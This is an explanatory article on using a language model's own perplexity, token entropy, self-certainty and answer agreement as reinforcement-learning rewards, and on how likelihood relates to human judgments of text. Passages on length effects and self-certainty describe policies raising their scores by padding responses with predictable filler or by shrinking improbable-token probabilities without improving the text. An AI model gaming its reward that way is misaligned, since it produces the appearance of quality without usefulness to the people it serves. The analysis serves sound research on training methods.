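# Perplexity, token entropy and other model-internal statistics as rewards for training language models

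## Perplexity, entropy and reward: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. After training it on large collections of documents, developers usually refine it by reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a procedure assigns each response a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-reward responses more probable. The reward normally comes from outside the model, either from people who compare responses or from a program that checks them against a known answer.

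An internal reward condenses the probabilities that the model computed while writing a response into a single score. It can, for example, favor responses with low perplexity, which means the model finds the text predictable, or low token entropy, which means the model's predictions are concentrated on a few tokens. Some versions instead score the agreement among several responses. These scores take little extra computation and are available for every prompt, even when nobody has an answer key. But the calculation doesn't include a reader's judgment, so the score is linked to a response's usefulness only through what the model's probabilities already reflect about good text and correct reasoning.

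### From next-token probabilities to perplexity and entropy

Language models work on tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually give different responses, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation.

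The probability of a whole response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Since no factor exceeds 1, the product shrinks as the text grows, whatever the quality of the text. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the $n$-th root of the inverse:

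$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)^{-1/n} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

If the four tokens of a reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.09 and the perplexity is $0.09^{-1/4}$, or about 1.83. The right-hand form gives the same figure, because the average negative log-probability is about 0.60 and $e^{0.60}$ is about 1.83. Roughly speaking, the reply is as predictable as if the model had chosen between 1.83 equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean that every token had probability 1.

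Token entropy describes a single position, and it covers all the tokens that could come next:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log P(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A distribution of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 over three tokens has an entropy of about 1.04 nats. The maximum for three tokens is about 1.10 nats, when all are equally likely, and the entropy is zero when one token has all the probability.

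Unlike perplexity, the entropy at a position depends only on the model's distribution, not on which token the text contains there. In the three-token example, the most likely token would add 0.69 to the sum of negative log-probabilities and either of the others would add 1.39. The entropy of 1.04 is the average of these values, weighted by each token's probability. So when a model samples its own text, the negative log-probability at each position equals the entropy on average. The two can differ widely on text written by someone else. If the model puts 0.99 on one word and the author wrote another, the entropy is close to zero but the negative log-probability of the author's word is large.

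### Grading a model and grading a response

Perplexity is a function of both a text and a model, and people use it for different purposes depending on which one they hold fixed.

Researchers traditionally use perplexity to compare models. They compute each model's perplexity on the same human-written text, which was not used in training, and prefer the model with the lowest figure. In a draft chapter of the same textbook on simple word-sequence models, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) report results for three models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On a test set of 1.5 million words from the same newspaper, perplexity was 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the preceding word, and 109 for one that uses the two preceding words. Lower perplexity is better here because the test set is a sample of what the model should imitate. Jurafsky and Martin warn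 that lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance in an application such as translation, though the two usually occur together, and that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

A fixed language model can score different texts by the probability it assigns to each. Spelling correctors and speech recognisers have long used such scores. For example, a corrector chooses "There are two midterms" over "Their are two midterms" because the model gives it a higher probability. This works well because the candidates are versions of one intended sentence, and the likelier version is usually the intended one. Open-ended responses to a prompt differ in what they claim, how much they explain and whether they help, so it is much less obvious that the likelier response is better.

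The same chapter illustrates the difference with a toy language whose only words are red, green and blue. Model A gives each word a probability of one third, while model B gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 3 under A and 1.89 under B, so B is the better model of that text. Under B alone, perplexity varies with the text, from 1.25 for five reds in a row to about 6.6 for "green blue red green blue". These last two figures rank the strings by how typical they are of B, but don't indicate which string anybody wanted.

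Pretraining, the first stage of training, lowers a model's perplexity on text that people wrote, while a low-perplexity reward lowers it on text that the model wrote. Low perplexity on human text counts as success because human text is reasonable to imitate. That reason doesn't apply to the model's own text, so the reward needs a different justification.

Experiments on this subject commonly use two kinds of model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses.

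### Reinforcement learning with groups of rollouts

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its parameters. The policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

The simplest method in wide use is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts, and each rollout $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage, which is how far a rollout's reward lies above or below the group average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

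$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose one rollout in a group of four gives the right answer and gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so the update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollout, including those in a clumsy or mistaken step, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others.

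GRPO uses clipping to limit the size of each update. It tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. Once this ratio moves beyond a narrow band around 1 in the favoured direction, the token stops contributing to the update. Clipping comes from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average as its estimate instead, which takes far less compute. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the advantage then measures only how a response compares with others to the same prompt. For that reason, practitioners often sample many responses per prompt, and the DeepSeek team sampled 64.

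When rewards are based on correctness, a group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong has advantages of zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. Scores computed from probabilities almost never tie exactly, so they produce an update on nearly every prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes tiny differences within a group count as much as large ones. In a group of two, rewards of 0.60 and 0.61 produce advantages of −1 and +1, exactly as rewards of 0 and 1 would. Some developers leave the division out. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), gives the example of the open model OLMo 3, whose developers dropped it to avoid inflating small differences on questions that are too easy or too hard.

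Many versions of GRPO also include a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The charge is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

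The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it becomes very large if the policy gives high probability to responses that are nearly impossible under the reference model. Splitting the logarithm shows that the penalty has two effects. It encourages responses that are probable under the reference model, and it encourages the policy to spread its probability over many responses. A reward for the policy's own log-probability counteracts the second effect.

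Researchers differ on whether to use the penalty. The DeepSeek team set $\beta$ to 0.04. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) allows $\beta$ to be zero, *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the term for simplicity and to save memory, and the survey by Wang and colleagues lists OLMo 3 and Mistral's Magistral among the models whose developers removed it. Removing it can hurt training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty grew worse over training when the reward came only at the end of a task and was rarely positive. However, those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty tied them to a recent snapshot of themselves, so the result is weak evidence about a large pretrained model anchored to a fixed reference.

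### Where rewards come from

GRPO accepts any number as a reward. In practice developers have relied mainly on human preferences and on automatic checks.

Preference-based rewards come from human comparisons of responses. In the standard procedure that Wang and colleagues describe, annotators rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score $r$ such that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if $a$ leads by one point, it is about 73%. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every rollout in place of the annotators.

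Verified rewards come from checking the response, by comparing its final answer with a known one, running tests on a program, or running a proof checker on a formal proof. The reward is usually 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. The distinction between verified rewards and rewards from a trained model is not always clear. The first GRPO experiments scored rollouts with a trained reward model, but that model's training data came from checking whether answers were correct.

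Preference data requires paid human judgment, and it goes stale as the policy changes. In a 2022 study, Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly every week on fresh feedback. PPO with a reward model also requires holding four networks in memory at once. Verified rewards don't need annotators, but someone has to collect problems with checkable solutions, along with their answers. Mistral restricted Magistral's training data to such problems, which rules out most of what people ask a chatbot to do. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists constructing good reward data among the field's open practical difficulties.

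Internal rewards are appealing because they are easy to compute. GRPO already computes the probability of every token in every rollout, because the clipping step uses them. Turning these probabilities into a score takes a few arithmetic operations and requires no annotators, answer keys or additional networks.

### What people want from a response

All these rewards are meant, at least for a general assistant, to increase human utility, which is how much a response is worth to the people who receive it. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate responses, by asking which of two responses they prefer, or by observing whether they succeed at the task they wanted help with. Researchers summarize the pairwise choices as a win rate (the share of comparisons that one model wins against another) or as Elo scores, which come from chess and place many models on one scale.

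These measurements are noisy. In Anthropic's study, the researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. The measurements also cover more than one quality. The same study collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model trained on only one set did worse than chance at predicting the other. What people approve of can also differ from what benefits them, since models tend to agree with users who are factually wrong, which Jurafsky and Martin call an obvious problem in education and health care.

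For many prompts, a useful response must be correct, but correctness is seldom all the reader needs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, using only automatic checks of correctness and format as rewards. Liu and colleagues report that it scored 71.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the model family it started from. Yet its responses were hard to read and mixed languages. To address this, DeepSeek added supervised training on well-written examples for the full R1 model, along with a reward for keeping to one language and, in a last stage, preference-based rewards for helpfulness and safety. The mathematics score alone would not have revealed the poor readability or the language mixing, and most training experiments with internal rewards report scores of that kind.

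## How internal statistics become rewards

Using a model's own probabilities as a reward requires only one change to GRPO. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Intuitor, which replaces the answer checker's verdict with a confidence score. The paper's main experiments use seven rollouts per prompt. Most of the other methods differ from Intuitor mainly in the score.

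### Scoring the tokens the model wrote

The simplest score is the mean log-probability of the tokens in a rollout of $n$ tokens:

$$r_{\text{logp}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)$$

The second equality comes from taking the logarithm of both sides of the definition of perplexity. The four-token reply from the previous section has a perplexity of 1.83, so its reward is −0.60. The maximum reward is 0, for a reply in which every token had probability 1. Ranking rollouts from highest to lowest reward orders them from lowest to highest perplexity.

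The literature usually calls this score "trajectory-level entropy". *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in one of the two versions of its method EM-RL. The entropy of a distribution over responses is the expected negative log-probability of a response drawn from it, so the name fits an average over many rollouts. But a single rollout has a probability and no entropy, and the update reinforces whichever rollouts are most predictable under the model. The method therefore minimizes perplexity on the model's own text, using only the probability of each token in the rollout.

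Agarwal and colleagues' original reward is the sum of the log-probabilities, not divided by $n$. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides this sum by $n$ and marks the formula as revised. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the average. Results reported for "EM-RL" can therefore come from either of two formulas, which treat length very differently.

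A close relative is the probability of the whole response:

$$r_{\text{prob}}(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, use $r_{\text{prob}}$ in a method called RLSC and derive it from majority voting. Voting selects the most common answer, so they looked for a measure of how much a model's samples agree. They chose the probability that two independent samples are identical, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2$, which is also the expected value of $r_{\text{prob}}$. If only three replies are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this sum equals 0.38. It reaches 1 when a single reply has all the probability.

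The product is the exponential of the summed log-probability, so it ranks rollouts in the same order as the original EM-RL reward but spaces them very differently. If one rollout in a group of four has a probability of $10^{-5}$ and the others about $10^{-9}$, the GRPO formula gives the most likely rollout an advantage of about 1.73 and the rest about −0.58, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

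RLSC samples 16 responses per question and, without using group averages, raises the log-probability of each in proportion to a weight of $\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) + \alpha$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy and $\alpha$ is a small constant. Li and colleagues report that even a small $\alpha$, such as 0.1, helps training, but for long responses 0.1 is usually far larger than the probability it is added to. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, so its weight is almost exactly 0.1, as is the weight of any other response of similar length and confidence. With $\alpha$ added, the weights therefore differ noticeably only when some responses are short or almost deterministic. RLSC samples at a temperature of 0.5, which concentrates the probabilities and makes this problem less severe.

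### Scoring the whole next-token distribution

The other version of EM-RL uses $H_t$, the token entropy at each position. The averaged form is

$$r_{\text{ent}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t$$

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also uses this reward in its method, RENT. Agarwal and colleagues again used the sum. The calculation requires the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary at each position, which the model already computes to sample.

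Entropy doesn't depend on which token the sampler draws, so an unlikely token lowers the entropy reward only if it makes the model less certain about what follows. The same token lowers the log-probability reward immediately. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the log-probability reward for shorter mathematical tasks where a few different solutions are plausible, and the entropy reward for long chains of reasoning, where being more deterministic at each step may keep the model from losing track of its reasoning.

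The two versions also train the model differently. The expected value of an internal reward can rise because high-scoring rollouts become more common, or because the probabilities behind the score change while the text stays the same. With an answer checker, it can rise only in the first way. Reinforcement learning normally treats each reward as a fixed number, so the entropy version of EM-RL makes low-entropy rollouts more common but leaves out the direct effect of the parameters on the entropies. Agarwal and colleagues also tested EM-FT, which uses only this direct effect. It samples responses and adjusts the parameters to lower the entropy at each position. For the summed log-probability, treating the reward as fixed doesn't change the expected gradient, because the omitted term averages to zero over rollouts. Since the summed log-probability and the summed negative entropy have the same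 expected value, the log-probability version's expected gradient equals the sum of those of the entropy version and EM-FT.

EM-RL's KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.001, so the part of the penalty that favors higher entropy cancels only one thousandth of the summed entropy reward.

Intuitor's score, self-certainty, also starts from the full distribution. It is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability, to the model's prediction:

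$$r_{\text{sc}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Self-certainty is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability, and it has no upper limit. Negative entropy is also a KL divergence, up to a constant, but in the opposite direction: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, U) = \log|V| - H_t$. Because the direction is reversed, entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's probability, while self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including the thousands that would make no sense in that position.

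Self-certainty comes from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), which used it to choose among finished responses without any training. In its experiments, divergence from the uniform distribution separated correct from incorrect responses better than the other confidence measures tested, and gave the best accuracy when there were many candidates. The paper suggests that averaging over a whole response can detect a single mistake because an early error lowers the model's confidence in later steps, even correct ones.

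RLSF, from *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), restricts the score to the final answer. At each answer token it takes the gap between the highest and second-highest probabilities. In He and colleagues' notation, with $c$ for the chain of reasoning and $a$ for the answer after it, the score is

$$r_{\text{gap}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\Big[\pi^{(1)}_t - \pi^{(2)}_t\Big]$$

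where $\pi^{(1)}_t$ and $\pi^{(2)}_t$ are the two largest values of $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, a_{<t})$ and $M$ normalizes the sum. Dividing by the number of answer tokens gives an average between 0 and 1. A high score means that, having reasoned as it did, the model saw no serious rival to the answer it gave. The program must be able to tell where the answer begins, and the experiments covered arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, where that is easy. RLSF also uses the score less directly than the other methods do. The model generates several chains of reasoning per question, and the scores turn them into preference data for training. This adds to the cost of training.

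### An example where the measures disagree

All these scores are high when the model is confident. They mostly agree when one token has nearly all the probability, but they can disagree when the distribution is less extreme. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, two possible predictions are A = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and B = (0.85, 0.1499, 0.0001).

| Measure | A | B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
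| Token entropy, in nats (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.42 | A |
| Self-certainty | 0.93 | 2.66 | B |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 0.85 | 0.70 | A |
| Log-probability, if the model writes its top token | −0.11 | −0.16 | A |
| Log-probability, if the model writes its second token | −3.00 | −1.90 | B |

A is the more decisive prediction in the ordinary sense, because its top token is more likely than B's and has no strong competitor. B's self-certainty is nevertheless almost three times as high because of its third token. The three negative log-probabilities in B are 0.16, 1.90 and 9.21, so the third token, which has one chance in ten thousand, supplies about 82% of their sum. If that token's probability fell to 0.00000001, with the difference going to the second token, self-certainty would rise from 2.66 to 5.73. The entropy would change by less than 0.001, and no reader would notice a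 difference in the text.

Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, which makes the imbalance greater. With 100,000 tokens, the token the model writes has a weight of one in 100,000 in the self-certainty at that position. The score therefore mostly measures how little probability the model gives to implausible tokens. The best-of-N results suggest that this contains information about correctness, but training can raise self-certainty by lowering those probabilities further, with little effect on what the model writes.

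### Scoring agreement between answers

The remaining rewards ignore token probabilities and compare the final answers within a group of rollouts. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, or TTRL, uses a majority vote. A program extracts the answer $a_i$ from each of $G$ rollouts, takes the most common one as if it were the answer key, and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that matches it:

$$r_{\text{maj}}(x,y_i) = \mathbb{1}\Big[a_i = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a]\Big]$$

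Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues say TTRL's drawbacks include the number of samples it needs, typically 64 per question, and the need to separate the answer cleanly from the reasoning.

EMPO, the method of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), groups answers by meaning and rewards each rollout with the size of its cluster, as a share of the group:

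$$r_{\text{cluster}}(x,y_i) = \frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

where $C(y_i)$ is the set of rollouts whose answers mean the same as that of $y_i$. A small language model can judge whether two answers share a meaning, so "one half" and "0.5" can end up in the same cluster even though a comparison of character strings would separate them. Agarwal and colleagues used a similar reward, the share of rollouts with the same extracted answer, as a baseline for EM-RL.

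Suppose eight rollouts give the answer 12 four times, 15 three times and 20 once. The vote gives rewards of 1, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 for each rollout that answered 12 and −1 for the others. The cluster sizes give rewards of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and advantages of about +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. If the correct answer is 15, both rewards push the model in the wrong direction, but the vote pushes against 15 about four times as hard. Neither reward depends on the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches 12 through a mistake gets as much credit as one that reaches it through correct reasoning.

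A model can be consistently wrong, and EMPO tries to reduce the harm this does by filtering questions by their semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution over clusters. Semantic entropy is high when the answers differ and low when they agree. EMPO drops questions above an upper threshold, where the model's answers are too uncertain to be reliable, and questions below a lower threshold. According to the paper, a model could otherwise learn to repeat its most frequent answer without careful reasoning.

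Rewards based on agreement between rollouts work best when a question has a short answer that several rollouts can reach. Agarwal and colleagues point out that majority voting can't be used for tasks such as code generation, where no single answer can be extracted. Clustering responses by meaning helps with differences in wording, but it doesn't help much when the meanings differ. For example, if the model writes eight letters of condolence that each say something different, each cluster has one member, every reward is 1/8, and the advantages are all zero. Scores based on token probabilities would still produce an update, but the calculation doesn't favor more comforting letters.

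### How length affects the scores

The probability of a whole sequence is a product of token probabilities, none greater than 1, so it can only fall or stay level as a response gets longer. The same is true of summed log-probability and, because entropy is never negative, of summed negative entropy. These rewards therefore favor short responses unless the additional tokens are certain.

Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens removes the pressure toward short replies, but it can favor long replies made of predictable tokens. For example, a ten-token reply in which every token has a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of about 0.028, while a 100-token reply in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a total of about 0.006. The short reply therefore scores higher on whole-sequence probability. The long reply scores higher on mean log-probability, at −0.05 against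 −0.36, but neither measure takes usefulness into account.

An average also rises when a response gains tokens that are more predictable than the existing ones. If the ten-token reply continues with 40 tokens of filler, each with a probability of 0.99, its mean log-probability improves from −0.36 to −0.08 and its perplexity falls from 1.43 to 1.08, although the ten tokens that contain the substance are as uncertain as before. Restating the question or repeating a sentence would also work as filler, because repeated text is usually easy for language models to predict. Averaged entropy has the same weakness. If the reward were the sum of the log-probabilities instead, the filler would lower it slightly, from −3.57 to −3.97.

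Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that self-certainty is less biased toward long outputs than perplexity or entropy, but those findings come from experiments on selecting finished responses. Self-certainty is still an average over positions, so a policy could learn to raise it by adding text with above-average scores. Padding the reasoning doesn't directly affect rewards computed only from the final answer. It doesn't change a vote, and it changes RLSF's gap only if it alters the model's confidence in the answer.

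In training runs, He and colleagues found that rewarding whole-sequence probability tended to shorten responses, while entropy rewards often led to padding with repetitive tokens. Li and colleagues also noticed shorter answers with RLSC but did not measure the change.

### A common form for most of the rewards

He and colleagues show that most of these rewards are versions of one expression. It uses the cross-entropy between an anchor distribution $q$ and the model's distribution $\pi$:

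$$H(q, \pi) = -\sum_{v} q(v)\log \pi(v)$$

The negative log-probability of a token measures how surprising the model finds it, and cross-entropy is the average surprise when tokens are weighted by $q$. The general reward is

$$r(x,y) = \psi\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} H(q_i, \pi_i)\right)$$

The index set $I$ contains either the $n$ positions in the response or a single element for the final answer. The sign $\sigma$ is +1 or −1, and $\psi$ is an increasing function. In the table below, $z$ is the quantity inside the large brackets, and a one-hot distribution gives a single item all the probability.

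| Reward | Anchor $q$ | $\sigma$ | $\psi(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | One-hot on the token written | −1 | $z$ |
| Whole-sequence probability (RLSC) | One-hot on the token written | −1 | $\exp(nz)$ |
| Negative token entropy (EM-RL, RENT) | The model's own distribution | −1 | $z$ |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Uniform over the vocabulary | +1 | $z - \log\lvert V\rvert$ |
| Cluster size (EMPO) | One-hot on the rollout's answer | −1 | $\exp(z)$ |
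| Majority vote (TTRL) | One-hot on the rollout's answer | −1 | $\exp(z)$ |

With a sign of −1, the reward is high when the model assigns high probability to the token it wrote, to its own typical choices, or to its answer. Self-certainty has the opposite sign because its anchor is uniform, so the reward is high when a token picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary would typically have very low probability under the model. For EMPO, the expression gives the probability that the model reaches the rollout's answer by any route, and the cluster's share of the group is an estimate of that probability. The vote is a limiting case with a very large number of rollouts and an extra step that moves all the probability to the most likely answer. RLSF's gap between two probabilities does not fit the pattern.

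He and colleagues' appendix contains two sign errors. The first is in the summary table, which adds $\log|V|$ to self-certainty. The definition of KL divergence requires subtracting it, as their later derivation does. For distribution A above, the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution is 2.03, and subtracting $\log 3$ gives the correct value of 0.93. This error is harmless in training because GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes any constant added to every reward. The second error is in the full formula for the negative-entropy reward, which has a minus sign in front of $\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$. That sum is already the negative entropy, so a program that used the printed formula would reward the model for being uncertain. The surrounding explanation and the summary table have the correct direction.

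The common form also hides the effect of length. He and colleagues describe $\psi$ as preserving the order of the scores, but for whole-sequence probability it contains $n$, so it preserves the order only among responses of equal length. This is why the ten-token and 100-token replies swap ranks. The same pair is a counterexample to a broader claim in the appendix, that a more probable response always earns more under the rewards with a negative sign and a sharply peaked anchor. The claim holds for whole-sequence probability but can fail for the mean log-probability when lengths differ. He and colleagues present the argument as a proof sketch and exclude self-certainty from it, because a very unlikely response can also pass through positions where the next-token distribution is far from uniform.

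The formula can also use a different model's surprise. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) uses a second language model, the verifier, to score each token the policy writes, and rewards the policy for tokens to which the verifier assigns high probability. This reward is no longer internal, but it still needs no answer key. Because training updates only the policy, the policy can't raise its score by becoming more confident in the same text and has to write text to which the verifier assigns higher probability.

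## How well likelihood tracks human judgments of text

Rewarding likelihood can make a model's responses more useful only if people tend to prefer text to which the model assigns higher probability. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from research on decoding, the procedure for turning next-token probabilities into text. Much of it dates from 2019 to 2022 and comes from models far smaller than today's.

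A decoding program can sample each token from the model's distribution or search for high-probability text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends several partial texts, often five or ten, by one token at each step and keeps the most probable results. If likelihood measured quality, a more thorough search would give better text.

### The most probable text

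In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that a translation model's most probable output was the empty string for more than half of the sentences in the English–German test set from a 2015 translation competition. This happened even though choosing the most probable text ought to work well for translation, since most sentences have only a few good translations. The model was a Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Stahlberg and Byrne combined beam search with a depth-first search that is certain to find the most probable output. An exact search is feasible because adding a token never raises a text's total probability, so a program can abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one.

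An empty translation can be more probable than a good one. Suppose the model gives the end-of-text marker a probability of 0.001 at the first position, so that the empty translation has a probability of 0.001. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a lower total probability of about 0.0008. Stahlberg and Byrne imposed a minimum length on the search and used the results to trace the empty outputs to a general bias toward short translations. Beam search usually failed to find the most probable translation, even with 100 partial translations in the beam, and they concluded that the translation system depended on these search errors to work well.

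A more thorough search can therefore make translations worse. *Neural Machine Translation*, a 2019 survey, reports results for a Transformer on the same language pair at different beam sizes. The BLEU score, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, peaked at a beam size of 10. With wider beams, the translations became shorter than the human ones and the score fell.

These results concern total probability, which is also the basis of RLSC and the original EM-RL reward. Ranking by mean log-probability would put the empty translation in the example below the full one, because the empty translation has a perplexity of 1,000 and the full one has a perplexity of 1.43. But dividing by length doesn't prevent repetition, which is the usual problem with highly probable text in open-ended writing.

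Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared machine-generated text with human text on likelihood, diversity and repetition. They concluded that maximizing likelihood is the wrong way to generate open-ended text. The most likely outputs were dull and extremely repetitive. Human writers avoid such repetition, even though it would make their text more predictable.

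Very unlikely text is also usually bad. The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so thousands of unsuitable tokens share a small amount of probability at each position. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) explains that sampling from the full distribution can therefore produce text that is incoherent or off-topic. As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.9.

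### Ratings across the range of likelihoods

To find out what happens between these extremes, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 passages of widely varying likelihood on a five-label scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". A 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote each passage as a continuation of the first 20 words of an existing text.

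The average rating rose with likelihood until the total log-probability reached about −58, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. Their continuations were normally 30 tokens long, so the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9. Because the length was fixed, total and mean log-probability rank the passages in the same order, and the fall can't be explained by the bias toward short text that spoiled the translations.

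The table below shows some of their examples, with perplexities calculated for 30 tokens. The researchers wrote the descriptions of quality themselves, since the crowdworkers only gave overall ratings.

| Opening | Continuation | Total log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a football team | Reasonable further reporting | −74 | 11.8 |
| Report on a football team | Repeats the opening | −14 | 1.6 |
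| Complaint about a phone menu | Strings of nonsense | −229 | About 2,070 |
| Complaint about a phone menu | Reasonable further complaint | −86 | 17.6 |
| Complaint about a phone menu | Repeats the opening | −23 | 2.2 |

Ordinary samples rarely went past the turning point. For one prompt, 99.5% of random samples had a log-probability below −58, so likelier text tended to get better ratings across nearly the whole range that the model normally produced. But the cutoff varied greatly by prompt, excluding almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others.

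A larger experiment in the same paper also supports some positive relation between likelihood and human judgments. Zhang and colleagues compared 20 decoding settings on 48 prompts and collected more than 38,000 paired ratings. Plain random sampling got the worst ratings of any standard method, and ratings improved as the settings restricted the model to likelier tokens.

But likelihood didn't account for all of this improvement. The researchers also paired samples from restricted decoding with plain random samples that had the same total log-probability. If likelihood alone determined quality, raters would have had no preference. They clearly preferred the samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier at every step, but the differences for the other settings were less clear. Readers can therefore notice a difference in quality between two passages of equal length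 and equal perplexity.

Zhang and colleagues also based a decoding method on their curve. It rejected every sample above the turning point and favored likelier samples among the rest. Raters liked its output less than that of any of the standard methods. The researchers suggest that no single cutoff suits all prompts, and that choosing likely tokens step by step produces some structure that a high total probability doesn't guarantee.

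They attribute the poor quality of random samples to the way language models learn. Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving human text a very low probability, but much less for giving some probability to bad text. Good text therefore tends to have a reasonably high likelihood, but a reward for likelihood relies on the converse, that text with a high likelihood is good, which holds less reliably.

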